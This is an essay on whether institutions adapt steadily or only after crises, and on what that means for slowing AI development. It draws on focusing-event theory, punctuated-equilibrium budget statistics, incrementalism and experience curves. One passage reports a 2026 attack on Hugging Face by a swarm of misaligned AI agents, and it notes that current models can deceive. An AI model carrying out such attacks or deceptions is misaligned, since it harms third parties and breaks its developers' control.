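# Do Institutions Adapt with Time or Only After Crises? What the Answer Means for Pacing AI

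## The question and the terms it needs

Institutional adaptation is the process by which governments, firms, professions and the public change their practices as they learn what a technology does. It happened in aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear power, where engineers wrote standards, legislatures set up regulators, and pilots and surgeons adopted procedures that their predecessors had not used. Scholars generally agree that institutions adapt, but they disagree about when, and in particular about whether a disaster has to come first.

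People who work on AI now have a practical stake in that dispute. In 2026 some of them publicly supported *pacing*, which means slowing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve without stopping work on them. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter, quoted in Reece (2026), on the possible need for "the option to buy time". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He added that the public would have time to deliberate.

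*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states the assumption behind pacing AI, that slowing the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement would give decision-makers and institutions more time to react thoughtfully. Extra time doesn't guarantee that they will. If developers slow down for a year and nothing goes visibly wrong, will governments, firms and the public be better prepared at the end of it?

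AI development has already been delayed on a small scale. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January, and Amodei said that no safety incident lay behind the delay. It is fairly easy to see how technical research would use extra time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety progress takes time, even if AI systems do most of the work. A laboratory with a good model and a free year can run a year's worth of experiments whether or not anyone outside notices. It is harder to say whether legislatures, regulators, hospitals and banks would also use the time to adapt.

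### What counts as adaptation

*Adaptation* means a lasting change in rules, organisations or practice that reduces harm from a technology or improves its use. It doesn't require legislation, so a new checklist can qualify, but an emergency measure that lapses after six months does not. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines the word more narrowly, as adjustments in the rest of society, taking as given which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. Under the narrow definition, a bank that tightens its identity checks because anyone can now clone a voice has adapted, but a developer that sets up a standing procedure for holding back dangerous models has not. The wider definition includes both, which suits a question about pacing because advocates of pacing want developers to use the time as well.

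"Better prepared" can mean better prepared than before (the absolute sense) or better prepared relative to the AI systems on the market (the relative sense). Regulators may know more in December than they did in January and still know less in proportion to those systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that institutions can improve and still fall behind if capability grows faster than the capacity to control it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows why this could happen with AI, whose capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. Some current rules set a developer's duties by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers can now also raise a model's abilities by using more computing power while it runs, so such a threshold may remain in force but no longer reflect what models can do. Slower development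 helps in the relative sense even if institutions learn no faster, because they have less to catch up with. It helps in the absolute sense only if people use the extra time to prepare.

Observers often mistake attention, a new law or a finished report for adaptation. Attention is the easiest to measure. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of floor debate in the US Congress, and in the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 was mentioned far more than any earlier outbreak. They estimated that each rise of about 1.7 million cases increased mentions by almost 70 per cent in Congress and more than 300 per cent in the newspaper. (They read their coefficients directly as percentages. On the logarithmic scale that such models normally use, the figure for Congress would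 mean roughly a doubling.) The estimate rests on only nine months of the pandemic, but its direction is not in doubt. However, counting mentions does not measure whether anyone changed how they prepare for disease.

Congress passed eleven pandemic laws between March and August 2020, including a two-trillion-dollar relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws provided stimulus money, supported testing and care, and loosened conditions on existing programmes, but none reformed existing institutions to prevent the next pandemic. They argue that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove learning, since many such laws only send more money through existing channels. The clearest learning they saw in the legislation was a modest change, when Congress loosened the limits on how small firms could spend their emergency loans after the firms complained. The study ended during the pandemic,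 too early to detect any slower reform.

Reports can lie unused for much longer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Continuity of Government Commission recommended ways for Congress to work remotely. Advocates of reform kept raising the idea, and the House of Representatives adopted remote hearings and proxy voting in May 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic left it little choice. It ended proxy voting in January 2023, so that measure fails the test of a lasting change. Still, the recommendation may have been useful simply because the House did not have to come up with the idea during an emergency.

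### Focusing events and near misses

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws government attention to a problem. He used it loosely, and in 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, gave it a definition that researchers could check case by case. Under Birkland's definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

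The Three Mile Island accident fits well. Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. DeLeo and colleagues applied the same test to COVID-19 and found that it fits badly.

| Birkland's element | Three Mile Island, 1979 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes: core damage within hours | No: weeks passed between the first reports and spread in the US |
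| Relatively rare | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Yes, mainly by what it revealed | Yes, on both counts |
| Concentrated on a place or community | Yes: the area around the plant, and the nuclear industry | No: global |
| Policymakers and public learn together | Very nearly: local radio had the news that morning | No: officials knew first |

Three Mile Island released little radiation, so it meets the definition mainly because it showed that a core could melt at a working American plant. Joint discovery, in which officials and the public learn of an event together, is the element that depends most on politics. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet leadership kept silent for about two days, until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. The same type of accident can therefore meet the definition in one country and not in another. Failures inside an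 AI company are similar, because staff may know of them well before anyone else does.

There is a strong case that the pandemic, unlike an earthquake, came with warning. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the US confirmed its first case on 20 January, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. DeLeo and colleagues' evidence on who knew first is more mixed. They give officials a lead of at least a week, which is weak support, but they also note that widespread press coverage began only in February and March, which is stronger.

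COVID-19 nevertheless took over the political agenda as a focusing event would, so the four researchers, including Birkland, revised the concept. Earlier work separated focusing events from *indicators*, the statistics officials use to track a slowly worsening problem. The revision places both on one continuum and sorts crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. Hurricanes, terrorist attacks and the SARS outbreak of 2003 build up fast and pass quickly. Crises like COVID-19 also build up fast, but their effects last. They open several *policy windows*, short periods in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, but lawmakers tend to use these for relief. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s built up slowly, ended soon and got little attention from American policymakers.

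Avian influenza is the interesting case for anyone who wants to slow AI. It built up slowly and lingered for years, never infecting more than 120 people in a year. Officials used the time to revisit how they organise for health emergencies and who bears liability for vaccines. They did this without a pandemic, though a small number of continuing human cases kept them aware of the danger.

The typology is a proposal based on one pandemic and some earlier case studies, and its account of short crises is not fully consistent. DeLeo and colleagues expect little learning from crises that come fast and pass quickly, because attention fades. Yet they credit the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress and producing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the US prevents and responds to spills.

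A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, two airliners on converging courses might pass safely because one pilot happens to look up. Birkland's definition can include near misses, since an event may qualify by suggesting harm that never occurs. Most don't meet its publicity requirement, however, because only the crew, the controller and perhaps the airline hear of them.

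In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but he worries that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. This case also differs from the airliners because the attack actually happened, and because the airliners needed luck to avoid disaster, while in his view the agents' limited abilities kept the damage small at Hugging Face. That limit weakens as models improve. An incident like this is a *warning incident*, meaning a visible AI failure or misuse, short of catastrophe, that gives evidence of a larger danger.

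### Three clocks

Institutions might learn as time passes, as they gain experience, or as visible harms accumulate. A slowdown in AI development would not necessarily add equally to all three.

Some work mainly needs calendar time. Officials can draft and negotiate a bill, or recruit and train inspectors, as well in a quiet year as in an eventful one. Other learning needs repetition, such as hours flown, patients treated or models tested. If one country runs 100 reactors for one year and another runs 50 for two, both gain 100 reactor-years of experience, but the second has had twice the calendar time. If serious accidents happened once in every thousand reactor-years (an invented figure), each country would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing one, so the number of visible harms would most likely be zero in both.

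Amodei's argument for why he now favours slowing down is essentially about experience. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to much effect. Researchers would have had extra months to study those dangers but no suitable models to examine. He compares this to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong.

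If he is right, the value of a year depends on the *capability level* at which it falls, meaning roughly what AI systems can do at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that *starting* the intelligence explosion earlier could also give society more time, by spreading it out so that its fastest part is slower. The relevant quantity would then be the number of months society spends at each level, which a delay in reaching the dangerous levels would not automatically increase.

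Visible harm may also have to accumulate. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan (2017), which found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that these open as communities gather experience of the same problem over time. This finding makes experience and harm harder to separate, and it is a reason not to expect a single event to be enough.

The effect of a slowdown depends largely on what developers slow. If they hold back new models but keep selling current ones, the public gets more time and more use at the present capability level. If they also restrict use, time still passes, but people outside the laboratories gain experience more slowly.

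### Three positions on an uneventful year

One school holds that institutions change mainly in bursts. The expense and effort of change, along with veto points, keep old rules in place long after the evidence has turned against them, until a visible harm overcomes the resistance and many rules change at once. On this view, an uneventful slowdown in AI development should produce hearings and reports but few lasting changes, and the scramble after the first disaster would be much the same, only a year later.

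Believers in *steady learning* think adaptation accumulates through routine work, experience and study, without needing a crisis. They predict that by the end of the quiet year, an outsider could measure improvements in the skill of inspectors, the quality of standards and the rate of failures. They expect larger improvements the more experience the year has added.

A third group holds that people draft plans, train staff and test designs in calm years, but that most of this work goes unused until a crisis opens a policy window. This group predicts that a calm year will change few rules but add to the stock of usable ideas and capable people. That stock helps only if a crisis comes and leaves enough intact for people to use it.

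An observer at the end of the year could therefore recognise steady learning fairly easily by looking for changed practice. Telling the burst view from the preparation view would be much harder, because the laws would look about the same under both. The difference would show at the next crisis, in whether officials used plans, staff and tested designs that the quiet year had produced, and whether these improved the response.

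## The view that institutions change in bursts

The fullest statement of the burst view is *punctuated equilibrium theory*, which the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the name from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for very long periods and then change quickly. Baumgartner and Jones wanted a single explanation for why most American government policies barely change from one year to the next, yet occasionally one changes enormously.

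### How a settled policy comes apart

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues begin their explanation with limited attention. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), they describe how Congress and the president can take up only a few prominent issues at a time and leave the rest to the officials, committee members and interest groups who specialize in them. This allows thousands of issues to advance at once, but the specialists change policy through small bargains that few outsiders notice.

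Sometimes one interest comes to dominate such a group, which Baumgartner and Jones then call a *policy monopoly*. A monopoly depends on an arrangement that settles who takes part in decisions and on a *policy image*, a simple and widely accepted idea of what the policy is for. If people associate a technology with progress and consider its details technical, most see no reason to get involved.

Pressure for change then tends to provoke counter-pressure. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones compare this *negative feedback* to a thermostat. For example, if an official favours business too heavily, consumer groups support a rival, and policy drifts back. Stability also comes from *friction*, the costs and veto points that keep an institution from responding in proportion to new information. Somebody has to notice a problem, persuade others to see it the same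 way, draft a remedy and get it past committees, courts and, in the US, supermajority votes.

A monopoly breaks when its opponents win acceptance for a different image of the issue. After losing inside the group, they take the issue to another *venue*, which is any body with authority to decide, such as a court, a state legislature or a congressional committee new to the subject. The newcomers have no stake in the old arrangement. Their hearings and rulings attract press coverage, the coverage attracts more politicians, and each step makes the next more likely, a process called *positive feedback*. In the late 1960s, during riots in many American cities, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner,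 Jones and colleagues don't think anyone can say which of the three came first. When interest fades, the agencies and rules that a burst produced usually stay, and a new group of specialists forms around them.

The best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the US, described in Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011). After the Second World War, the government promoted nuclear power as a way to get lower bills, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Public attention then faded, and the Atomic Energy Commission, a few congressional committees and the industry ran policy with little interference for over twenty years. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety, often at public hearings on plant licences. In the 1970s, critical press articles started to outnumber favourable ones, and more congressional committees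 took an interest. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to licensing decisions the Commission had already made, and states and localities used planning laws to delay construction.

The Three Mile Island accident did not happen until March 1979. Cairney says it cemented the new image in the public's mind, but he also notes that nobody had commissioned a new plant since 1977. Politics was not the only cause, because building costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown more slowly since the oil shock of 1973. Still, the expert dissent, the hearings and the court rulings all came before the accident.

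### The budget test

Baumgartner and Jones could be criticised for picking dramatic cases, so they looked for a test that covered all of government and chose budgets. With colleagues, they adjusted about sixty categories of US federal spending for inflation and calculated how much each changed every year from 1947.

Their benchmark was the normal curve, a bell shape in which most values lie near the average and extreme ones are very rare. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) argue that a government that responded to each problem in proportion should produce normally distributed changes in policy. At any time thousands of mostly unrelated problems are getting better or worse, and by the central limit theorem, the combined effect of many independent changes approximates a normal curve.

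Actual budget changes don't follow a normal curve. Cairney reports figures from Jones and Baumgartner's book *The Politics of Attention* (2005). In a set of roughly 3,300 yearly changes, a normal curve would give about 15 to 20 outliers, but the actual data contained 75 increases of more than 160 per cent. A huge number of changes were tiny, clustered around a rise of 4 per cent a year after inflation. There were fewer moderate changes than a normal curve would predict. Statisticians call a distribution with this tall peak and these fat tails *leptokurtic*.

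*Kurtosis* puts a number on the shape. To calculate it, one takes the average fourth power of the distance from the mean and divides it by the square of the variance:

K = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and fatter tails score higher. Kurtosis raises each change's distance from the mean to the fourth power, so a change ten times as far out counts ten thousand times as much, and one freak year can dominate the result. Many researchers therefore prefer *L-kurtosis*, which uses distances without raising them to a power. It is a ratio based on random draws of yearly changes. The numerator uses draws of four changes, and is a quarter of the average value of the gap between the largest and smallest minus three times the gap between the middle two. The denominator is half the average gap between two changes drawn at random. Evenly spread values score 0, a normal curve scores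 0.123, and the score approaches 1 when nearly all values sit in the middle and a few lie very far out.

Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, calculated L-kurtosis for US federal spending from 1947 to 2009:

| Distribution | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.123 |
| Mandatory spending (set by standing formulas, such as pensions) | 0.454 |
| All federal spending | 0.571 |
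| Domestic discretionary spending (set each year by Congress) | 0.579 |
| Defence | 0.622 |

If friction causes the pattern, then institutions where it is harder to act should show more of it. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic (2018), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, summarise the main tests. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) compared fifteen American data series and found the least punctuation in election results and stock market returns, which feed into policy, more in congressional hearings, and the most in laws and budgets. A 2009 study by Jones and colleagues of public budgets in several countries found severe punctuation in all of them, to a degree that varied with how hard each system makes it to reach a decision.

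Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues found the same ordering within the US, Belgium and Denmark. This is probably the best evidence for friction, because it doesn't depend on the normal curve. Institutions in the same country face the same problems, so if budgets change in a different pattern from parliamentary questions, the difference must come from the institutions. Jensen (2009), who studies welfare states, argues that veto points therefore delay change and then make the eventual burst larger.

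Fat tails can also come simply from pooling spending lines that differ in volatility. The central limit argument applies to the combined effect of many problems, whereas the budget histogram pools the separate lines. Suppose that changes in every line follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent in half the lines and 20 per cent in the other half. The pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 5.9, compared with 3 for a normal curve, although no line had ever gone through a burst. Baumgartner and Epp's table shows that budget lines do differ this much. Fourteen of its 67 categories had no punctuation in over sixty years, while a handful had more than fifteen. We can't tell from the histogram alone whether institutions alternate between calm and upheaval or whether some government programmes are calm and others volatile.

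Researchers also disagree about how to measure this pattern. Breunig and Jones (2011), in *Stochastic Process Methods with an Application to Budgetary Data*, surveyed the statistical tools for comparing whole distributions, and many later studies rely on L-kurtosis. Workman and Thomas (2024) note that critics now propose t-scores, Gini coefficients or fitted Pareto curves as better measures of the tails. Researchers have found the general pattern of many tiny changes and some huge ones in many countries, but its exact size, and how much of it friction explains, are still unclear.

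### A burst without a disaster

An invented example shows how friction alone can produce a burst. Suppose that pressure for some reform grows by 1 unit a year, and that the institution acts only when pressure reaches 5. It does nothing for four years. In the fifth it corrects by 5 units at once, pressure returns to zero, and the cycle repeats. An institution without friction would correct by 1 unit every year. Over ten years both institutions change by 10 units in total, but the one with friction does so in two jumps of 5 units and doesn't change in the other eight years.

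No accident or scandal occurs in this example. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes, whose violence comes from strain that friction has allowed to build up, not from a sudden harder push. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues use the example of a sandpile. If grains drop on it slowly and steadily, most of the slides are small but some are huge, and it doesn't take an unusually large grain to set off a huge one.

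A disaster can still change when the institution acts. If an accident in the second year adds 3 units of pressure, the total reaches 5 immediately and the institution acts three years early. Lower friction would also help, because an institution that acts at 2 units makes a smaller correction every other year and never falls more than 2 units behind.

The example assumes that pressure keeps accumulating, which may be wrong. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to fade once people see how much a solution would require them to give up, whether or not anyone has solved it. Suppose a quarter of the existing pressure fades each year before the new unit arrives. Pressure rises from 1 to 1.75 to about 2.3 and approaches 4, but never reaches 5, so the institution will not act until a shock supplies the difference. Burst theorists who think disasters are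 necessary are in effect assuming that pressure fades.

### What sets the bursts off

Baumgartner and Epp looked for the causes of punctuations in 3,581 yearly changes in federal spending. They counted the largest 5 per cent of increases and the largest 5 per cent of cuts as punctuations. New presidents did not make punctuations noticeably more common. They made up 10.12 per cent of changes in a presidency's first budget and 10.04 per cent in other years.

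Press attention did only slightly better. For this test they had data on ten spending categories over about a decade, so they widened the definition to the top and bottom tenth of changes. Among topics that often made the front page of the *New York Times*, 23 per cent of changes qualified, against 19 per cent for the rest. They read this as support for the idea that attention drives policy, but the figures represent 6 of 26 changes and 16 of 84, and one fewer in the first group would have erased the difference.

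Public opinion gave a stronger result on one of three measures. After a sharp swing in the public's general mood about a policy area, 34 per cent of the following budget changes were punctuations, compared with 17 per cent otherwise. The gap was only about 3 to 5 percentage points for the other two measures, people's spending preferences and the problems they named as most important.

The differences were clearest between types of programme. Social Security, which pays pensions by formula to a slowly changing number of retired people, had no punctuations. Disaster relief had 26 according to their table (their text gives 29), the joint highest of any category. Hurricane damage varies a lot from year to year, and relief spending varies with it. Baumgartner and Epp conclude that even a government without friction would sometimes produce bursts if it responded to unstable events, revenues or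 opinion.

Of the 26 punctuations in disaster relief, 11 were increases and 15 were cuts, as one would expect if money arrived after a storm and went away again the next year. Temporary relief of this kind isn't adaptation, so these punctuations are weaker evidence that harm drives change than they first appear.

In other cases, institutions changed greatly without a disaster. Germany's citizenship law of 1913 survived the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and decades of postwar democracy. In 1999 the Bundestag replaced it with a law that let children born and raised in Germany become citizens regardless of their parents' descent. Beyer and colleagues connect this with a gradual change in the tone of press coverage, from concern about the place of migrant workers to shared civic identity. American tobacco policy also changed gradually. A close group of agricultural interests controlled it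 until evidence of harm to health accumulated from the 1950s onward. The surgeon general's report of 1964 gave that evidence official standing, and health committees, courts and state governments later took over the issue. Smoking killed enormous numbers of people, but no sudden event revealed the harm.

Politicians and journalists also copy one another. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, studied parliamentary questions and media coverage in Belgium in the 1990s and found that friction and cascades of such copying contributed independently to the punctuated pattern. Some bursts attract little attention. In a study of British law-making from 1911 to 2008, which Baumgartner and Epp cite, John and Bevan identified 26 large changes that had press coverage and 11 that *The Times* didn't mention when Parliament was passing them.

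Because the theory allows so many possible triggers, researchers can fit it to almost any large change after the fact. In a 2018 review of this research, Kuhlmann and van der Heijden criticised how loosely scholars had applied the theory. Beyer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, concede that the literature is "still somewhat vague" about what shifts national attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues say they can't foresee when the next punctuation will come or how it will turn out. Baumgartner and Epp add that they know of no study that has recorded which indicators officials use when they make these decisions.

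### The argument against an uneventful slowdown

Applied to AI, the burst view offers an argument against relying on a quiet slowdown, and it is easiest to assess as a series of premises:

1. Institutions change mainly in bursts.
2. Visible harm sets off the bursts.
3. A slowdown without incidents removes what sets them off.
4. So such a slowdown buys little adaptation.

The budget data support only the first premise, and the support is stronger for spending than for rules. Baumgartner and Epp found no punctuation between 1947 and 2009 in the budget line for consumer and occupational health and safety. Yet Congress created two major agencies funded by that line during those years, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970 and the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. Budget data can therefore fail to show the kind of change that matters most here.

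Baumgartner and Jones also accept that institutions sometimes evolve gradually along with the issues they handle. They and their colleagues cite Berkman and Reenock's (2004) finding that American states that reorganised their administration in small steps could avoid sweeping reorganisations later. If that holds more widely, small reforms can make an institution less dependent on bursts.

The budget data can't establish the second premise. The histogram shows the size of each change but not its cause, so it would look the same whether every jump had followed a disaster or none had. Most of the nuclear burst came before the accident, and Baumgartner and Jones's own theory allows for slow accumulation as well as sudden shocks. We would need case evidence to tell whether disasters nonetheless cause much of the reform that occurs.

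A weaker second premise, that a major change requires an issue to win national attention, is much easier to defend. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues treat such attention as necessary but not sufficient for a punctuation. The conclusion then becomes that a quiet slowdown will probably not produce major legislation unless something other than harm brings AI to the top of the agenda, which is weaker than concluding that a quiet slowdown is nearly useless. The ordering by friction also suggests that hearings could take place in the meantime, since they come more easily than laws.

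The third premise depends partly on whether slower development would mean fewer incidents. Even if it did, the forces that changed nuclear policy before 1979 could still operate in a quiet year. Experts can dissent in public, as some laboratory staff already have, plaintiffs can sue, and state legislatures can act when Congress does not. The conclusion also assumes that quiet periods don't affect which changes a later burst brings, which people who stress preparation deny.

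The burst theorist's best remaining argument is that a slowdown can prevent reform, rather than make room for it, if the pressure on an institution drains away over time. Suppose that an institution acts once pressure passes 5 units, that rapid AI progress adds 2 units a year, and that a quarter of the total drains away annually. Pressure passes 5 in the fourth year and the institution acts. If developers halve the pace, so that progress adds only 1 unit a year, pressure never rises above 4 and the institution never acts.

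That result depends on AI progress itself generating the pressure. If the pressure comes from work that takes calendar time, such as finishing studies, persuading officials and building coalitions, it grows at the same rate however fast AI develops. Without a leak, an institution that would have acted in the fifth year still does, and by then AI systems have advanced only half as far.

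## The view that institutions learn steadily over time

People who think institutions learn steadily can cite the burst theorists' own budget data, in which a typical yearly rise was about 4 per cent after inflation. A programme growing at that rate doubles in about 18 years, though no single year would count as a burst. A histogram of yearly changes can't show how far policy has moved over two decades.

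On the steady-learning view, most adaptation comes from small changes that accumulate. These changes also tend to help, because the people doing the work can see the results of earlier ones. There is good evidence that small changes accumulate, but the evidence that they improve matters is more mixed.

### Muddling through

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagined an official who has to set policy on inflation. In theory, the official could rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing the free market and abolishing all controls. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem. Real officials, he argued, aim at something simple, such as stable prices, and compare a few options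 that differ slightly from current policy.

Lindblom called this method successive limited comparisons, or muddling through, and it is now usually known as *incrementalism*. Officials change policy a little at a time, so they have a fair idea of what to expect, can check last year's prediction against the result, and can reverse a mistake before it becomes serious. Much of what they learn is known only to them. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* reproduces a passage on urban traffic control in which an official knows the whole sequence of past steps and outsiders do not, so each finds the other's reasoning puzzling.

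The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that small steps work only if current policy is broadly satisfactory, and if both the problem and the available remedies stay much the same from year to year. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because officials may adjust a rule for last year's models and then have to apply it to quite different ones. This is an argument for slower development that is separate from the risk of accidents, because officials learn more from each adjustment if models change less before the next one.

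### Learning as a source of policy

In a 1974 study of British and Swedish social policy, Hugh Heclo argued that political scientists paid too much attention to power. Governments also "puzzle", he wrote, meaning that officials are often uncertain what to do. He found that civil servants had shaped pensions and unemployment insurance more consistently than parties, elections or interest groups had, largely by reacting to the results of earlier policy.

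Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) tested this idea on British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. Hall defined *social learning* as a government deliberately changing a policy's goals or methods in response to past results or new information. He distinguished three things a government can adjust, which are the policy's goal, the instrument used to reach it, and the instrument's setting. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its weekly amount.

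Hall used the term *first-order change* for changes to only the settings of existing policy instruments. The Treasury made such changes in every annual budget, adjusting taxes and spending in response to how the economy had done.

*Second-order change* replaces a policy instrument but keeps the goal. In 1974–75 public spending rose by £4.9 billion more than the government's published plans and announced changes could explain. Treasury officials, who had been planning spending by volume, responded with cash limits, which capped each department's spending in pounds. They tried the limits on public building programmes and extended them to other spending in 1976. The overrun that prompted the change was an embarrassment rather than a disaster, and outside groups had not campaigned for cash limits.

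*Third-order change* alters the goals as well. After 1979 the Thatcher government made inflation its main concern instead of unemployment, and controlled the money supply instead of adjusting taxes and spending. Inflation and unemployment had risen together in the 1970s, which the prevailing Keynesian theory could not explain. Forecasts failed, and Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund in 1976. The Treasury lost its near-monopoly on economic advice, and economic policy was debated in the press and then in an election. The change did not come from officials quietly learning, and British economists were still overwhelmingly Keynesian when it happened.

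Hall's evidence supports steady learning for policy settings and instruments but not for goals. He argues that years of small adjustment don't automatically lead to a change of goals. His cases also show that officials can learn the wrong thing. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced limits on bank lending with control through interest rates, relying on a long series of its own studies that had wrongly found the demand for money to be stable. The money supply rose by 60 per cent in 1972–73, and the government went back to quantitative controls.

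Later researchers have disputed the sharp line between changes of goal and other policy changes. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, argue that a set of ideas can fail without being replaced wholesale, and that battles inside the administration may matter as much as political ones. Carstensen, in *Of Paradigms and Power*, finds that British leaders from John Major to David Cameron redefined the dominant economic ideas bit by bit. A crisis also isn't enough to guarantee a change of goals. *Paradigms and Paradox* points out that the global financial crisis did not produce such a change, though Hall's account implies it should have.

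In a quiet year, much of the useful work on AI policy would be on settings and instruments, such as how evaluators test a model or what a developer has to report. Hall's cases suggest that officials can make such changes without a crisis. Persuading a government that promotes AI to start restraining it would be a change of goal, which is less likely in a quiet year.

### Gradual change under old rules

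*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, argues that piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. It uses the example of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, which Labour set out to abolish in the early twentieth century but never did. Instead, successive governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change, and predict which is likely based on how easily opponents can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

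| Kind | What happens | Example | Likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules compete with old ones and gradually replace them | Markets in China eroding state-controlled arrangements | Weak vetoes, little discretion |
| Layering | New rules sit alongside old ones and change how they work | European governments adding voluntary pensions to public schemes | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
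| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect | Japan's ruling party leaving parliamentary seats where they were as voters moved to the cities | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
| Conversion | People put existing rules to a new use | The YMCA turning from a mainly religious mission to broader community work | Weak vetoes, much discretion |

Baumgartner and Jones, who hold the burst view, argue that veto points hold back change until pressure is strong enough to overcome them. Mahoney and Thelen disagree, because they think reformers facing strong vetoes often avoid them by adding new rules or letting the old rule decay.

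An agency may also do a great deal without a new law. Congress created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its staff then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the US ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This is an imperfect example of learning in calm times, since the 1960s were turbulent, but most of the change came after the statute.

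However, institutions can change gradually without learning or improving. Mahoney and Thelen explain gradual change mainly by struggles over who gains from a rule, and drift usually means that a rule works less well each year. The computing-power thresholds in current AI rules are drifting in this way. In an uneventful year, some institutions will drift rather than learn.

### The experience curve

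The best quantitative evidence for steady learning comes from factories. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relationship the *experience curve*:

y = a × x⁻ᵇ

Here x is the number of units made so far, y is the cost of the latest one, a is the cost of the first and b measures how fast people learn. On an 80 per cent curve, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 0.8, so 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100:

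| Units made so far (x) | Cost of the latest unit (y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 51.2 |

In the learning-curve formula, learning depends on how many units a factory has made, not on how much time has passed or whether there has been an accident or crisis. A factory that makes its first eight units in a month is as far down the curve as one that takes a decade, and a factory that closes for a year learns nothing during that year.

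That matters for any plan to slow AI. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to read 100,000 scans a year, and doctors fail to catch 100 of its errors in the first year. On an 80 per cent curve, they would be missing 80 errors per 100,000 scans by the end of the second year. If a slowdown also cut the hospitals' use of the system to a quarter, the rate would fall only to about 93. If the hospitals stopped using it altogether, the rate would stay at 100.

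Now suppose that developers replace the system every year and that doctors have to start again with each new one. The rate would be 100 at the end of every year. If developers kept the same system on the market for four years, it would fall to 64. A slowdown in new models can therefore speed up learning about current ones, provided that people keep using them. (In reality some experience would carry over from one system to the next, so the gap would be smaller.)

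One reason for caution about the curve is that output in a growing industry tends to rise by a steady percentage each year. If x grows like eᵍᵗ, then y falls like e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ, a steady yearly decline. We therefore can't tell from most industrial data whether experience or time lowered costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when government orders drove output up and down for reasons unrelated to cost. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend over time. If AI is similar, a slowdown that cut deployment would lose a large part of the learning but not all of it.

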